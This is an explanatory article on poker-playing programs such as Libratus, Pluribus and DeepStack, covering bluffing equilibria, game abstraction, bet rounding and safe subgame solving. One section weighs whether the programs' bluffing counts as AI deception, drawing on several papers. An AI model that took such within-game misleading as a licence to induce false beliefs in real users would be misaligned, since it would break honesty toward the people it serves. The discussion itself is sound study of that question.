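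Bluffing does not always require randomness. In a model that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their founding work on game theory, the first player bets high and low hands and checks the ones in between, for much the same reason that a player checks the queen in Kuhn poker. The first player bets the lowest hands every time. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this equilibrium disappears once the bettor can choose among many bet sizes, and gives another in which the bettor bluffs at random with low hands.

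### No mind to fool

These derivations use only the sizes of the pot and the bet, the order of play, and how often each player holds each kind of hand. They don't depend on the opponent's mood, character or gullibility, so Player 2's one-in-three rate is the same against a timid person, a suspicious person or another copy of the program. One could call the 3/4 probability of a king the queen-holder's belief, and the argument does assume an opponent who would exploit a wrong frequency, but anyone who chooses the action that wins more on average would do that.

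Counterfactual regret minimization doesn't even solve the indifference equations. The regrets from self-play push the average frequencies towards values that satisfy them.

People who explain the programs often use psychological language. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Brown says "the AI knows" that opponents would fold if it bet only good hands. His reason for bluffing is correct, but a program can follow the resulting strategy without representing that reason, because it needs only the probability of betting at each information set.

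### Whether a bluff is deception

Some writers on AI risk count such bluffing as deception. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that a range of AI systems have "learned to deceive" people, and it lists Pluribus among them because it bluffs. Live Science's *'Master of deception'* fairly reported their view that they had found evidence of "learned deception" in Pluribus. The paper describes a video in which Pluribus bet heavily without the best cards and the other players folded. It says this ability to misrepresent its hand helped Pluribus reach superhuman performance, but mistakenly describes the game as heads-up poker when Pluribus played the six-player game.

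Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. Under this definition, a system deceives if it shows a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to produce false beliefs and serves some other outcome, such as winning a game. The system doesn't need to have beliefs or goals, or to aim at the false belief.

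Player 2's bet with the jack is regular, and it serves the outcome of winning chips. Whether it induces a false belief depends on the opponent. A novice with the queen may fold because they are sure Player 2 has the king. But a Player 1 who knows the equilibrium correctly thinks there is a 3/4 chance of a king and a 1/4 chance of a jack. This player also folds some of the time, since folding and calling are equally good, so a fold is not evidence that anybody was fooled. Pluribus bluffs successfully in the video, but we can't tell from it what the professionals believed when they folded, and professionals expect some large bets to be bluffs.

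A similar puzzle comes up in biology when a predator imitates its prey's mating signal. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, asks whether the signal still deceives once the prey have adjusted to it. If mates and predators send it equally often, it no longer indicates which of them sent it, and the essay notes that some writers accept that it has stopped being deceptive. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, a bet still carries information at equilibrium, because it comes from the king three times out of four. When it comes from the jack, it misleads even a Player 1 who holds the queen and knows Player 2's strategy, lowering their estimate of the chance that Player 2 has the jack from 50% to 25%.

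The economist Joel Sobel, in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), calls behaviour deceptive, roughly, if it leaves the audience with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. Player 2 always bets the king, so if Player 2 had checked, Player 1 would have known that the card was the jack. Betting the jack is therefore deceptive, even though Player 1's beliefs are accurate on average. Betting the king moves Player 1's beliefs towards the truth, so it is not deceptive. Sobel says that mixed equilibria in zero-sum games of this kind are typically deceptive. He would not call the bluff a lie, because a lie needs a message with an accepted meaning and a bet has none.

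He also writes that deception needs a "theory of mind", by which he means that the sender has a model of how the audience interprets the message. This requirement makes the programs harder to classify. During self-play, the computer has a strategy for the opponent's seat, which specifies how the opponent responds to each bet but not what the opponent believes. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* similarly distinguishes agents that learn deceptive behaviour by trial and error from agents that aim to influence another's inferences. Bluffs that come from accumulated regrets are much closer to trial and error.

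Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, avoid the problem by defining deception through its effects. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver's belief differs from the sender's, the receiver responds rationally to that belief, and the response benefits or could benefit the sender. The jack bet meets this definition when Player 1 folds the queen, since Player 2 wins a chip instead of losing one. Read literally, though, the definition is too broad for poker, because it doesn't distinguish the bluff from the bet it imitates, an honest bet with the king. When Player 2 bets the king, Player 1 still thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the card is the jack, Player 2 knows it is the king, and a call wins Player 2 an extra chip.

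Chen and colleagues contrast their approach with an older philosophical view that defines deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something false. By this definition, a person who bets the jack hoping that the opponent will think "king" is deceiving. A person who has memorized the one-in-three rule and consults a random number may not be, because following the rule doesn't require caring what the opponent thinks. Libratus and Pluribus are closer to the second person. Some researchers treat a language model's written reasoning as a clue to its intentions, but these programs write none. Researchers can instead examine the algorithm, which computes payoffs and probabilities and contains no step designed to create a false belief.

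In an appendix, Park and colleagues answer that intentions may be easier to have than this suggests. On one family of theories, a system has a belief or a goal if attributing it gives a powerful explanation of the system's behavior. This approach may help with systems whose workings nobody understands, but Kuhn's calculation already gives the exact frequency of the jack bet, and adding a wish to mislead explains nothing more. At most, the approach supports attributing a goal of winning chips, which is different from a goal of creating false beliefs.

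Their main reply is that the dispute over definitions matters less than the harm AI systems could do by spreading false beliefs and undermining trust. For managing risk, they argue, the relevant question is whether the behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. This seems right where there is a victim like somebody who pays a forged invoice, who loses the money whatever went on inside the system that produced it. The argument is weaker for poker, because someone who loses chips to a bluff is playing a game in which everyone knows that bets may be bluffs. *The Moral Poker Face*, a philosophical paper, holds that bluffing is a type of deception and is permissible at the poker table, but points out that everyday life lacks this shared knowledge.

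Inner workings also matter for risk, which the reply doesn't address. People worried about AI deception want to predict where it will occur next, and they can't do that from a record of successful bluffs without knowing what produced them. In Kuhn poker, the bluffing rate follows from the bet size, the pot size and the cards, and the strategy has no entries for decisions outside the game.

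## Game abstraction and the blueprint

For heads-up no-limit hold'em, counterfactual regret minimization would have to fill in a table that is far too large. Lisý and Bowling (2016) note in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that the strategy for limit hold'em takes up 11 terabytes. The no-limit game has 10<sup>161</sup> decision points and is roughly 10<sup>148</sup> times larger.

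Researchers therefore build an *abstraction*, a smaller version of the game that merges similar hands and leaves out most bet sizes. They solve the smaller game and use the solution as a guide to the real one. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, reports a reduction from 10<sup>165</sup> game states to 10<sup>14</sup>. The *blueprint* is the strategy for the whole abstracted game, computed before play begins.

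### Merging hands

Merging some hands loses no information. Before the flop, the two and six of spades play the same as the two and six of hearts, so the 1,326 possible pairs of cards reduce to 169 kinds of hand. Later rounds have too many hands even after such duplicates are removed, so the computer must also treat some different hands as identical, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush. The table combines the figures for Libratus with those in Brown and Sandholm's (2019) *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

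| Betting round | Distinct hands | Groups in Libratus's blueprint | Groups in Pluribus's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 169 | no merging | no merging |
| Flop | 1.3 million | no merging | 200 |
| Turn | 55 million | 2.5 million | 200 |
| River | 2.4 billion | 1.25 million | 200 |

An average river group contains about 1,900 hands in Libratus and 12 million in Pluribus. These groups would be too coarse for play against professionals, so both programs compute a finer strategy during the hand, after the early betting.

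To form the groups, the computer needs a measure of similarity. The obvious measure is *equity*, the probability of winning plus half the probability of tying, but hands with the same equity can call for different play. For example, a middling pair and four cards to a flush might both have an equity of 50% on the turn. The pair will still be middling after the last card, but the value of the other hand depends on whether that card completes the flush.

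Potential-aware abstraction deals with this by working backwards. It first groups river hands by equity. For each turn hand, it then calculates the probability that the last card will lead to each river group, which gives a histogram. It compares histograms by *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. Suppose the pair always ends at 50% equity, and the flush draw ends at 0% or 100% with equal probability. All the probability has to move by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. A slightly better pair that always ends at 55% is 0.05 away from the first pair, so the method puts them in the same group.

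K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the hands into a fixed number of groups. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) still calls this method state of the art for two-player hold'em. Pluribus used a version of it during play, while its blueprint used k-means on what Brown and Sandholm call "domain-specific features".

These abstractions also discard some information about earlier cards so that they can represent a player's present hand in more detail. This breaks a condition of the theorem behind counterfactual regret minimization, that players never forget what they knew. Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues point out in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* that without this condition, some algorithms lose their guarantees and others are not even well defined.

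All the hands in a group share one row of the table and therefore one strategy. Suppose a group contains two equally common hands. Raising earns 30 chips more than calling with the first and 10 chips less with the second. The combined regret favours raising, so the program raises with both hands and gives up 10 chips whenever it holds the second. Brown and Sandholm say that such hands "fight" over the group's strategy. Hands that a good player would have folded much earlier also influence the shared strategy. Skipping actions with very negative regret saves time and also reduces this influence, because the computer visits those hands less often.

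Equity also may not capture what makes a hand useful. Ganzfried helped Brown and Sandholm build Claudico, a forerunner of Libratus that lost to four professionals in 2015. In one hand, the shared cards included three spades, and Claudico bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 without holding a spade. A very large bluff can be part of an equilibrium strategy, but a worthless hand with a spade is a better choice for it, because holding a spade makes it less likely that the opponent has a strong flush. On the river, Claudico put the worst hands in a single group whether or not they contained a spade. Its developers removed the largest bets partway through the match, although Dong Kim, one of the professionals, later told Ganzfried that the program had been profiting from them.

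### Choosing the bets

A player with 20,000 chips can have nearly 20,000 possible raises. Pluribus's blueprint allows between one and 14, depending on the situation. Each is a fraction or multiple of the pot, or all-in. The blueprint allows the most sizes before the flop, where Pluribus usually plays directly from it. On the turn and river, the first raise can be half the pot, the pot or all-in, and later raises can only be the pot or all-in. These limits still leave 664,845,654 possible action sequences, of which 413,507,309 were reached in training.

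Most of Libratus's bet sizes are simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Brown and Sandholm based them roughly on the sizes that the best programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition had used most often. An optimization algorithm picked some of the sizes for early in the hand.

An abstraction can give the two players different options. According to *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021), Libratus could open the river betting with 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, or all-in. Its simulated opponent could bet only 0.35, 0.65 or 1 times the pot, or all-in.

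It would be better to compute the right bet sizes, but Brown and Sandholm explain in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that it is hard to know which actions matter without solving the game, and the game is too big to solve without first leaving actions out. Even knowing the best actions would not be enough. Ganzfried and Sandholm show in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* that a program can sometimes do better if its abstraction includes suboptimal actions and excludes optimal ones.

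Once the abstraction was ready, computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server with less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. Claudico's strategy had taken several months on 961 cores. Memory during play limited the size of Pluribus's abstraction, which Brown and Sandholm chose so that a compressed blueprint would fit on a machine with 128 gigabytes.

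### What people supplied

Brown and Sandholm write that the techniques in Libratus use no expert domain knowledge or human data. This is a fair description of the algorithm that solves the abstraction, which would work on any game of the right form, but it is less accurate for the abstraction itself. Libratus's bet sizes came partly from earlier poker programs, and people had picked some of those programs' sizes manually, as Claudico's developers did. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm decided the candidate raises "by hand", after looking at which sizes earlier versions of the program used. People also decided how many groups of hands to have, what would count as similar and how to interpret an unfamiliar bet.

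The computer assigned hands to groups and then calculated the probability of every action. But people largely determined which situations the programs could distinguish and which moves were available to them. A blueprint cannot include a bet of three times the pot unless that size is on the list of allowed bets. Libratus could expand its list to a limited extent by adding bet sizes overnight that its human opponents had used.

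### Rounding an unfamiliar bet

Human opponents can bet any amount. If a program's abstraction includes bets of $100 and $200, it can treat $101 as $100 with little harm, but $150 isn't close to either. Programs once usually picked the closest size, as *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* describes. An opponent who knows where the program switches from one size to the next can exploit this, so later programs choose at random between the two neighbouring sizes.

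Claudico and Pluribus both used a rule called the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*. Let the opponent's bet be $x$ and the nearest sizes in the abstraction be $A$ and $B$, all as multiples of the pot. The program treats the bet as $A$ with probability

$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)},$$

and otherwise as $B$. Suppose the pot is $100 and the opponent bets $150, so that $A = 1$, $B = 2$ and $x = 1.5$. Then

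$$f(1.5) = \frac{0.5 \times 2}{1 \times 2.5} = 0.4.$$

The program responds as if to a $100 bet 40% of the time and as if to a $200 bet 60% of the time.

These odds follow from the arithmetic of bluffing. A defender who can beat only a bluff calls the $100 bet half the time and the $200 bet a third of the time. Mixing these responses gives a calling rate of 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is exactly right for a $150 bet. The formula always gives the correct calling rate in this simple case.

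After rounding a bet in a real hand, the program makes its later decisions with the wrong pot size. In one hand against the professionals, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit. It had put in close to 10,000 chips, but because it had rounded a raise down, it looked up a strategy for a player who had put in around 7,000, and folded. With the true pot, it needed to win only about 25% of the time for a call to be profitable, and it would have won about 33% of the time against the hand its opponent held. In another hand, Claudico treated a small raise as a call, which the rule did only about 3% of the time, and later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its stack.

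Ganzfried calls this the "off-tree problem" and argues that no choice of bet sizes or rounding rule would remove it, because an abstraction small enough to solve must have gaps. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, seems to have considered it Claudico's biggest weakness.

Brown and Sandholm measured the error from rounding in a small poker game with three bet sizes, one of which they left out of the abstraction. With the best rounding method, the program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game. Calculating a new response to the missing bet, as Libratus does later in a hand, reduced this to 119. Libratus and Pluribus both still round some bets early in a hand. Libratus limits the error by including many bet sizes at that stage, while Pluribus usually rounds a preflop raise only if it is within $100 of one in its blueprint.

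### When more detail makes a strategy worse

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed that making an abstraction more detailed can make the resulting strategy worse. They used Leduc hold'em, a game small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. Its deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one card, and one shared card is dealt after a round of betting.

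Adding detail to an abstraction sometimes makes the resulting strategy much less exploitable, but not reliably. In one abstraction, neither player could tell a private jack from a queen, and the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the full game. When both players could distinguish all three ranks, exploitability rose to 359.9. In a no-limit version with all-in as the only bet, exploitability was 238.0. Adding a pot-sized bet raised it to 373.3, and adding bets of half the pot and twice the pot as well lowered it to 94.0.

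Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number where they meet:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player does best to choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees an average of 5⅓. In an abstraction that contains only row B and column c, the row player must choose B, which earns at least 5 in the full game, so the exploitability is only 1/3. If we add row A to the abstraction, the solution is to play A every time, because A earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. But in the full game the column player can respond to A with d, which leaves the row player with nothing, so the exploitability rises to 5⅓. Adding A let the row player exploit a weakness that the column player had only because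 the abstraction left out d.

The problem cannot arise if only the player's own side of the game is simplified and the opponent's side is left in full. In Leduc hold'em, a strategy computed this way had an exploitability of just 219.3, even though it did not depend on the player's own card until the shared card appeared. But in a game as large as hold'em, leaving even one player's side in full is usually impractical.

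Up to 2009, the program that solved the largest abstraction had, roughly speaking, won the annual competition each year, so finer abstractions seemed to help against other programs. Brown and Sandholm write that more memory would have given Pluribus a finer blueprint and better performance. They may well be right about its results against opponents, but a finer blueprint would not necessarily be less exploitable.

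### The local best response test

For years, nobody could measure how exploitable the full-size no-limit programs were. Lisý and Bowling found a cheap way to get a lower bound, which they called *local best response*. Their test program plays ordinary hands against a poker program whose strategy it can consult. After each action, it updates the probability of all the hands the opponent could have, without merging any of them. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value, on the assumption that the opponent may fold immediately but that otherwise both players will check to the end. With a pot of $P$ and no bet to match, a bet of $b$ is worth

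$$\phi P + (1-\phi)\big[w(P+b) - (1-w)b\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probability that the opponent folds and $w$ is the probability of winning if the opponent calls.

This is a crude way to play, since it looks only one action ahead. But the test program follows the rules of poker, so a worst-case opponent must win at least as much on average as it does. The table shows the program's winnings in mbb/game. In the last two columns, the program only checked or called until the turn, because it otherwise tended to bet too much too early.

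| Program tested | Fold and call only | With pot-sized and all-in bets | With 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Unmerged hands, few bets | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 24 mbb/game separated the top three in their matches. But Lisý and Bowling found, with 97.5% confidence, that each of the four competition programs had an exploitability above 3,180 mbb/game. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/game, less than a quarter of what these programs would have lost to a worst-case opponent.

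The middle column suggests that merged hands were the main cause. Competition programs nearly always include pot-sized and all-in bets in their abstractions, so they had little or nothing to round. The last row shows the effect of unfamiliar bets on a program that distinguished every hand but included only pot-sized and all-in bets. Against those bets, even a full best response could win only 90 mbb/game. Against other sizes, the program lost 2,403 mbb/game when it rounded to the nearest size and 1,981 when it rounded at random. Because memory was limited, reducing the error from merging hands increased the error from rounding bets, and vice versa.

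These programs could beat others despite being highly exploitable. Slumbot beat Act1, the least exploitable of the four. Lisý and Bowling expected Brown and Sandholm's Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 competition, to be highly exploitable too, but they did not test it because its developers could not take part before the deadline.

They concluded that getting close to equilibrium in the full game would require a substantially different method. Five years later, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) called methods based on abstraction "mostly obsolete". Libratus and Pluribus both use abstraction, but Libratus normally plays directly from its blueprint only in the first two betting rounds, and Pluribus only in the first.

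## Safe subgame solving in Libratus

In the last two betting rounds, Libratus computes a new strategy during the hand instead of following its blueprint. It does this for a *subgame*, the rest of the hand from a publicly known point, with every combination of private cards still possible. A subgame is small enough for the computer to treat every private hand separately and consider many bet sizes. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* calls this repeated calculation the key breakthrough behind superhuman play.

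A poker program cannot search from the current position alone, as a chess program can, because the best strategy in a subgame may depend on what the players could have done in other parts of the game.

### A coin toss

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a small game. Only Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands, and can then sell the coin or play. On average, selling earns Player 1 50 cents after heads and loses 50 cents after tails. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar from Player 1 if right and losing a dollar if wrong.

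Once Player 1 has chosen to play, Player 2 does best to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75% of the time, even though the guessing subgame looks symmetrical. On average, playing then earns Player 1 50 cents after heads and loses 50 cents after tails, the same as selling, so Player 1's overall average is zero. Player 2 cannot improve on this, because Player 1 can always average zero by selling every time. If Player 2 instead guessed heads and tails equally often, Player 1 could sell after heads for 50 cents and break even by playing after tails, for an average profit of 25 cents.

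If the two selling prices are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, although nothing inside the guessing subgame has changed. In poker, a player can avoid reaching a subgame by, for example, folding earlier or betting a different amount.

### Unsafe solving

A program could deal with this by assuming that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. This assumption gives a probability for each hand the opponent could hold, and the program solves the subgame as if those probabilities were fixed. Earlier poker programs used this method, which Brown and Sandholm call *unsafe subgame solving*.

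In their example, the blueprint has Player 1 play three quarters of the time after heads and half the time after tails. The coin is therefore heads 60% of the time when Player 1 plays, so under unsafe solving Player 2 always guesses heads. Player 1 can respond by selling after heads, which earns 50 cents, and playing after tails, which earns a dollar, for an average of 75 cents.

The blueprint for Player 2 is deliberately poor. It guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and gives up the dollar the rest of the time. Even so, it loses at most 50 cents on average, so unsafe solving has made Player 2 more exploitable. Unsafe solving assumes Player 1's earlier choices are fixed, but Player 1 can change them in response to the new strategy.

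### The augmented subgame

Safe solving lets the opponent decide which hands to bring into the subgame. Brown and Sandholm add an extra choice at the start and call the result an *augmented subgame*. It works as follows:

1. The computer deals the opponent a random hand.
2. It deals Libratus a hand from its range, using the probabilities that follow from Libratus's own strategy up to that point.
3. The opponent either takes a fixed payment, which ends the game, or enters the subgame. The payment is the blueprint's estimate of what the opponent's hand is worth there.
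4. If the opponent enters, both players continue to the end of the hand, with no merging of hands and with more bet sizes than in the blueprint.

The computer solves this game with CFR+. Libratus then uses its own half of the solution and discards the opponent's half.

If a new strategy gave some opposing hand more than its payment, the simulated opponent would enter the subgame with that hand more often, and the computer would adjust Libratus's strategy to defend against it. The calculation therefore produces the probabilities of the opponent's hands, whereas unsafe solving fixes them in advance.

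In the coin toss, playing against the blueprint earns Player 1 nothing after heads and 50 cents after tails, so those are the payments. If Player 2 never gives up and guesses heads with probability $p$, playing earns Player 1 $1-2p$ dollars after heads and $2p-1$ after tails. Neither amount exceeds its payment when $p$ is between 1/2 and 3/4. Always guessing heads is outside that range, and Player 1 would respond by entering after every tails and winning a dollar.

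### Margins and the 2Δ theorem

The simplest safe method, called *resolving*, accepts any strategy that gives no opposing hand a higher expected value than it could get against the blueprint, so it can return the blueprint unchanged. It was designed to save memory by reconstructing parts of a strategy when needed, rather than to improve the strategy.

A later method, *Maxmargin*, is designed to do better than the payments require. The *margin* for an opposing hand is its payment minus what the opponent can earn with it by entering the subgame. Maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In the coin toss, the margins are $2p-1$ for heads and $\tfrac{3}{2}-2p$ for tails. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p=5/8$, which reduces Player 2's worst-case loss from 50 cents to 37.5.

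Both methods guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, if each payment is what the hand would earn from best play against the blueprint. Against a poor blueprint, those payments are high and barely constrain the new strategy. A better payment is what each hand would earn against the best strategy available in the subgame. In the coin toss, these payments are 50 cents for heads and −50 cents for tails. Only $p=1/4$ meets both limits, so these payments are enough to recover the equilibrium guess.

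The exact values are unknown in a large game, but a rough solution can estimate them well. In a two-round version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. Its solution gave a value of 35 mbb/game for the better seat, close to the 37 that perfect play wins, even though the strategy from the abstraction could lose 21 mbb/game in that seat.

*Estimated-Maxmargin* uses estimates from the blueprint as the payments. Let $\sigma^*$ be the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames being solved. If every estimate is within $\Delta$ of what the hand would earn against $\sigma^*$, the new strategy $\sigma'$ satisfies

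$$\text{exp}(\sigma') \le \text{exp}(\sigma^*) + 2\Delta.$$

Each $\Delta$ comes from a different step of the proof. Against $\sigma^*$, no hand earns more than $\Delta$ above its estimate, so the smallest margin is at least $-\Delta$. Estimated-Maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible, so the strategy it picks also has a smallest margin of at least $-\Delta$. Against that strategy, then, no hand earns more than $\Delta$ above its estimate. The estimate may be $\Delta$ too high, so the opponent earns at most $2\Delta$ more with any hand than against $\sigma^*$. Working back to the start of the game means averaging over chance events and taking the opponent's best action, and neither step can make this excess larger.

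Suppose the coin-toss estimates are 70 and −70 cents instead of 50 and −50, so $\Delta$ is 20 cents. The method now guesses heads 15% of the time. Player 1's best response is to play after heads for 70 cents and sell after tails for −50 cents. This averages 10 cents, which is within the theorem's upper bound of 40 cents.

The theorem does not measure how exploitable Libratus was. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that a strategy computed with estimated payments can in theory be more exploitable than the blueprint, although their short demonstration paper, *Libratus*, says the solver guarantees a result no worse than the blueprint. Libratus also used unsafe solving once in each hand, when it first reached the third betting round, because unsafe solving often works well and needs less precomputed information. It used safe solving after that. The proof is for Maxmargin, but resolving did far better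 than Maxmargin in experiments with estimated payments.

### Hands that require an earlier mistake

Earlier safe methods ensured that an opponent holding a seven and a two of different suits on the turn gained nothing from the new strategy, even though a good player would have folded that hand before the flop. This guarantee restricted how the program could play against more realistic hands.

Libratus raises the simulated opponent's payoff for not entering the subgame with such a hand by the size of the mistake the opponent must have made to reach the subgame with it. The simulated opponent then has less reason to enter with that hand, so the new strategy can defend better against other hands. Even if the hand does a little better in the subgame as a result, reaching the subgame with it is still a mistake.

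The same thing happens in the coin toss. Under the blueprint, playing after heads earns nothing, while selling would earn 50 cents. Raising the payment for heads by 50 cents changes the Maxmargin solution from $p=5/8$ to $p=1/2$, and Player 2's worst-case loss falls from 37.5 cents to 25 cents.

A program has to divide this allowance among all the subgames that a mistake could lead to. Suppose a mistake costs the opponent 50 cents and leads to one of two subgames with equal probability. If the program changes its strategy in only one of them, it can let the opponent win a dollar more there, because the opponent reaches that subgame only half the time. Allowing an extra dollar in both would let the opponent gain a dollar from a 50-cent mistake.

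Sharing the allowance this way can be too cautious. The two-round test games have 1,755 possible flops, and in many of the resulting subgames the share doesn't help. Multiplying every share by 1,755 weakened the guarantee but generally lowered exploitability. In one game, the best multiplier was about 1,000, while 100,000 was worse than no allowance.

The payments are only estimates, so requiring every opposing hand to earn less than its payment can also be a mistake. Suppose two opposing hands have payments of 1 and 10. One strategy holds them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. A strict method selects the first because the second exceeds a payment by 0.01. Brown and Sandholm replaced each fixed payment with a random amount around the estimate, which usually lowered exploitability further.

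### Solving again after an unforeseen bet

Suppose the strategy Libratus has just computed covers bets of 100 and 200 chips, and the opponent bets 150. Libratus builds a new subgame that starts immediately after that bet, rather than rounding it to 100 or 200.

The payment for each opposing hand is now what the opponent could have earned with it from the best action the earlier strategy covered, which might be checking with one hand and betting 200 with another. The new strategy is meant to leave the opponent no better off, with any hand, by choosing the unforeseen size. Brown and Sandholm found that the earlier strategy needs to include only a few nearly optimal actions for these payments to be accurate.

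This is called *nested subgame solving* because each new subgame lies inside the last. In the last two betting rounds, Libratus solved a new subgame every time the opponent bet. When it first solved a subgame in a hand, it also raised or lowered all its own bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%, so opponents kept facing unfamiliar amounts.

During play, the solver used 50 nodes of a supercomputer for each game. Nested solving took about 3 million core-hours in total, compared with 6 million for the blueprint. Solving subgames in the first two rounds would have taken too much computation, so in those rounds Libratus usually rounded bet sizes missing from the blueprint to nearby sizes.

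### What the experiments found

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability exactly in smaller versions of hold'em with at most three betting rounds. In the first experiment, they allowed only two bet sizes, so no bet was unforeseen. They solved a subgame once, at the start of the last round. The table gives exploitability in mbb/game for the larger of their two-round games. The columns show how many groups the blueprint sorted the 1.3 million flop hands into.

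| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Resolving with estimated payments | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| The same, with allowance for mistakes and random payments | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.84 |

Unsafe solving greatly improved the two coarser blueprints, but it made the finest one almost ten times more exploitable. A better blueprint therefore does not prevent unsafe solving from failing. The full safe method reduced the finest blueprint's exploitability from 41.4 mbb/game (printed as 41.3 in the Libratus paper) to 9.84.

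Unsafe solving sometimes did better than safe solving. In the smaller two-round game with the finest blueprint, its exploitability was about a quarter of the safe method's. The exploitabilities differ by a factor of ten between the two papers that report this result, but the ratio is the same. In the three-round game, the blueprint alone had an exploitability of 346, unsafe solving 79.3 and safe solving 72.6. Safe methods had existed for three years before Libratus, but nobody used them in practice because they lost to unsafe solving in direct play. The argument for safe solving is that it avoids the occasional cases where unsafe solving produces a highly exploitable strategy.

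For unforeseen bets, the main gain came from calculating a response, whether or not the solving was safe. In the small game with a missing bet size, nested unsafe solving cut exploitability from 1,465 mbb/game to 148, and nested safe solving cut it to 119.

The full game is too large for an exact measurement, so Brown and Sandholm played versions of Libratus against their earlier program Baby Tartanian8. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

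| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest actions in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone roughly tied with the older program. Removing rare actions seemed to help, but it makes a strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable, so the full agent did not do this in the last two betting rounds.

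In the third row, Baby Tartanian8 never had to round a bet by Libratus. Libratus still won by 59 mbb/game, nearly as much as with its full range of bets. Its advantage therefore came mostly from calculating a better strategy during the hand, and much less from betting amounts its opponent had to round. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the annual competition by 12 and 24 mbb/game.

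### DeepStack

Researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague independently developed a similar method for DeepStack. The program has no blueprint for the whole game. It calculates a new strategy every time it has to act, uses it for one action and throws it away. The researchers call this *continual re-solving*.

Between decisions, DeepStack keeps its own range and a list of limits on what each opposing hand should be able to earn. The limits play the same role as the payments in Libratus. DeepStack updates this information as the hand goes on:

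- After its own action, it adjusts its range to reflect how often it would have taken that action with each hand. It replaces the limits with the values it has just calculated for the action.
- After a new shared card, it removes hands that are no longer possible and uses the values it calculated for that card.
- After the opponent's action, it changes neither the range nor the limits.

The opponent's action requires no update because the limits already allow for the opponent's best action. DeepStack begins its next calculation from the actual pot, so it never has to round an opposing bet. It does not need to track the opponent's range either, although it uses an estimate of that range to speed up its first calculation in each round. If DeepStack acts first in the round and the estimate is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

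Before the turn, calculating to the end of the hand takes too long, so DeepStack uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond the current round. Each network receives the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand either player could hold. The developers trained one network on 10 million random turn situations, which took more than 175 core-years to solve. They used that network to help solve a million flop situations, on which they trained a second network. None of the training data came from human games.

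DeepStack has a theorem much like the one for Libratus. If the networks' errors are below $\epsilon$ and the program runs $T$ iterations of CFR at each decision, its exploitability is less than

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. To play at human speed, however, the program considers only a few bet sizes, and the developers say that this voids the theorem. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) also warns that wrong predictions from the networks could make the strategy highly exploitable.

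The available tests did not find such a weakness. The local best response program, which had won thousands of mbb/game from competition programs, lost between 383 and 775 mbb/game to DeepStack in four settings. This is good evidence that DeepStack avoided the large errors of earlier programs, but not that it was close to equilibrium, because a more capable opponent might find weaknesses that this simple test misses.

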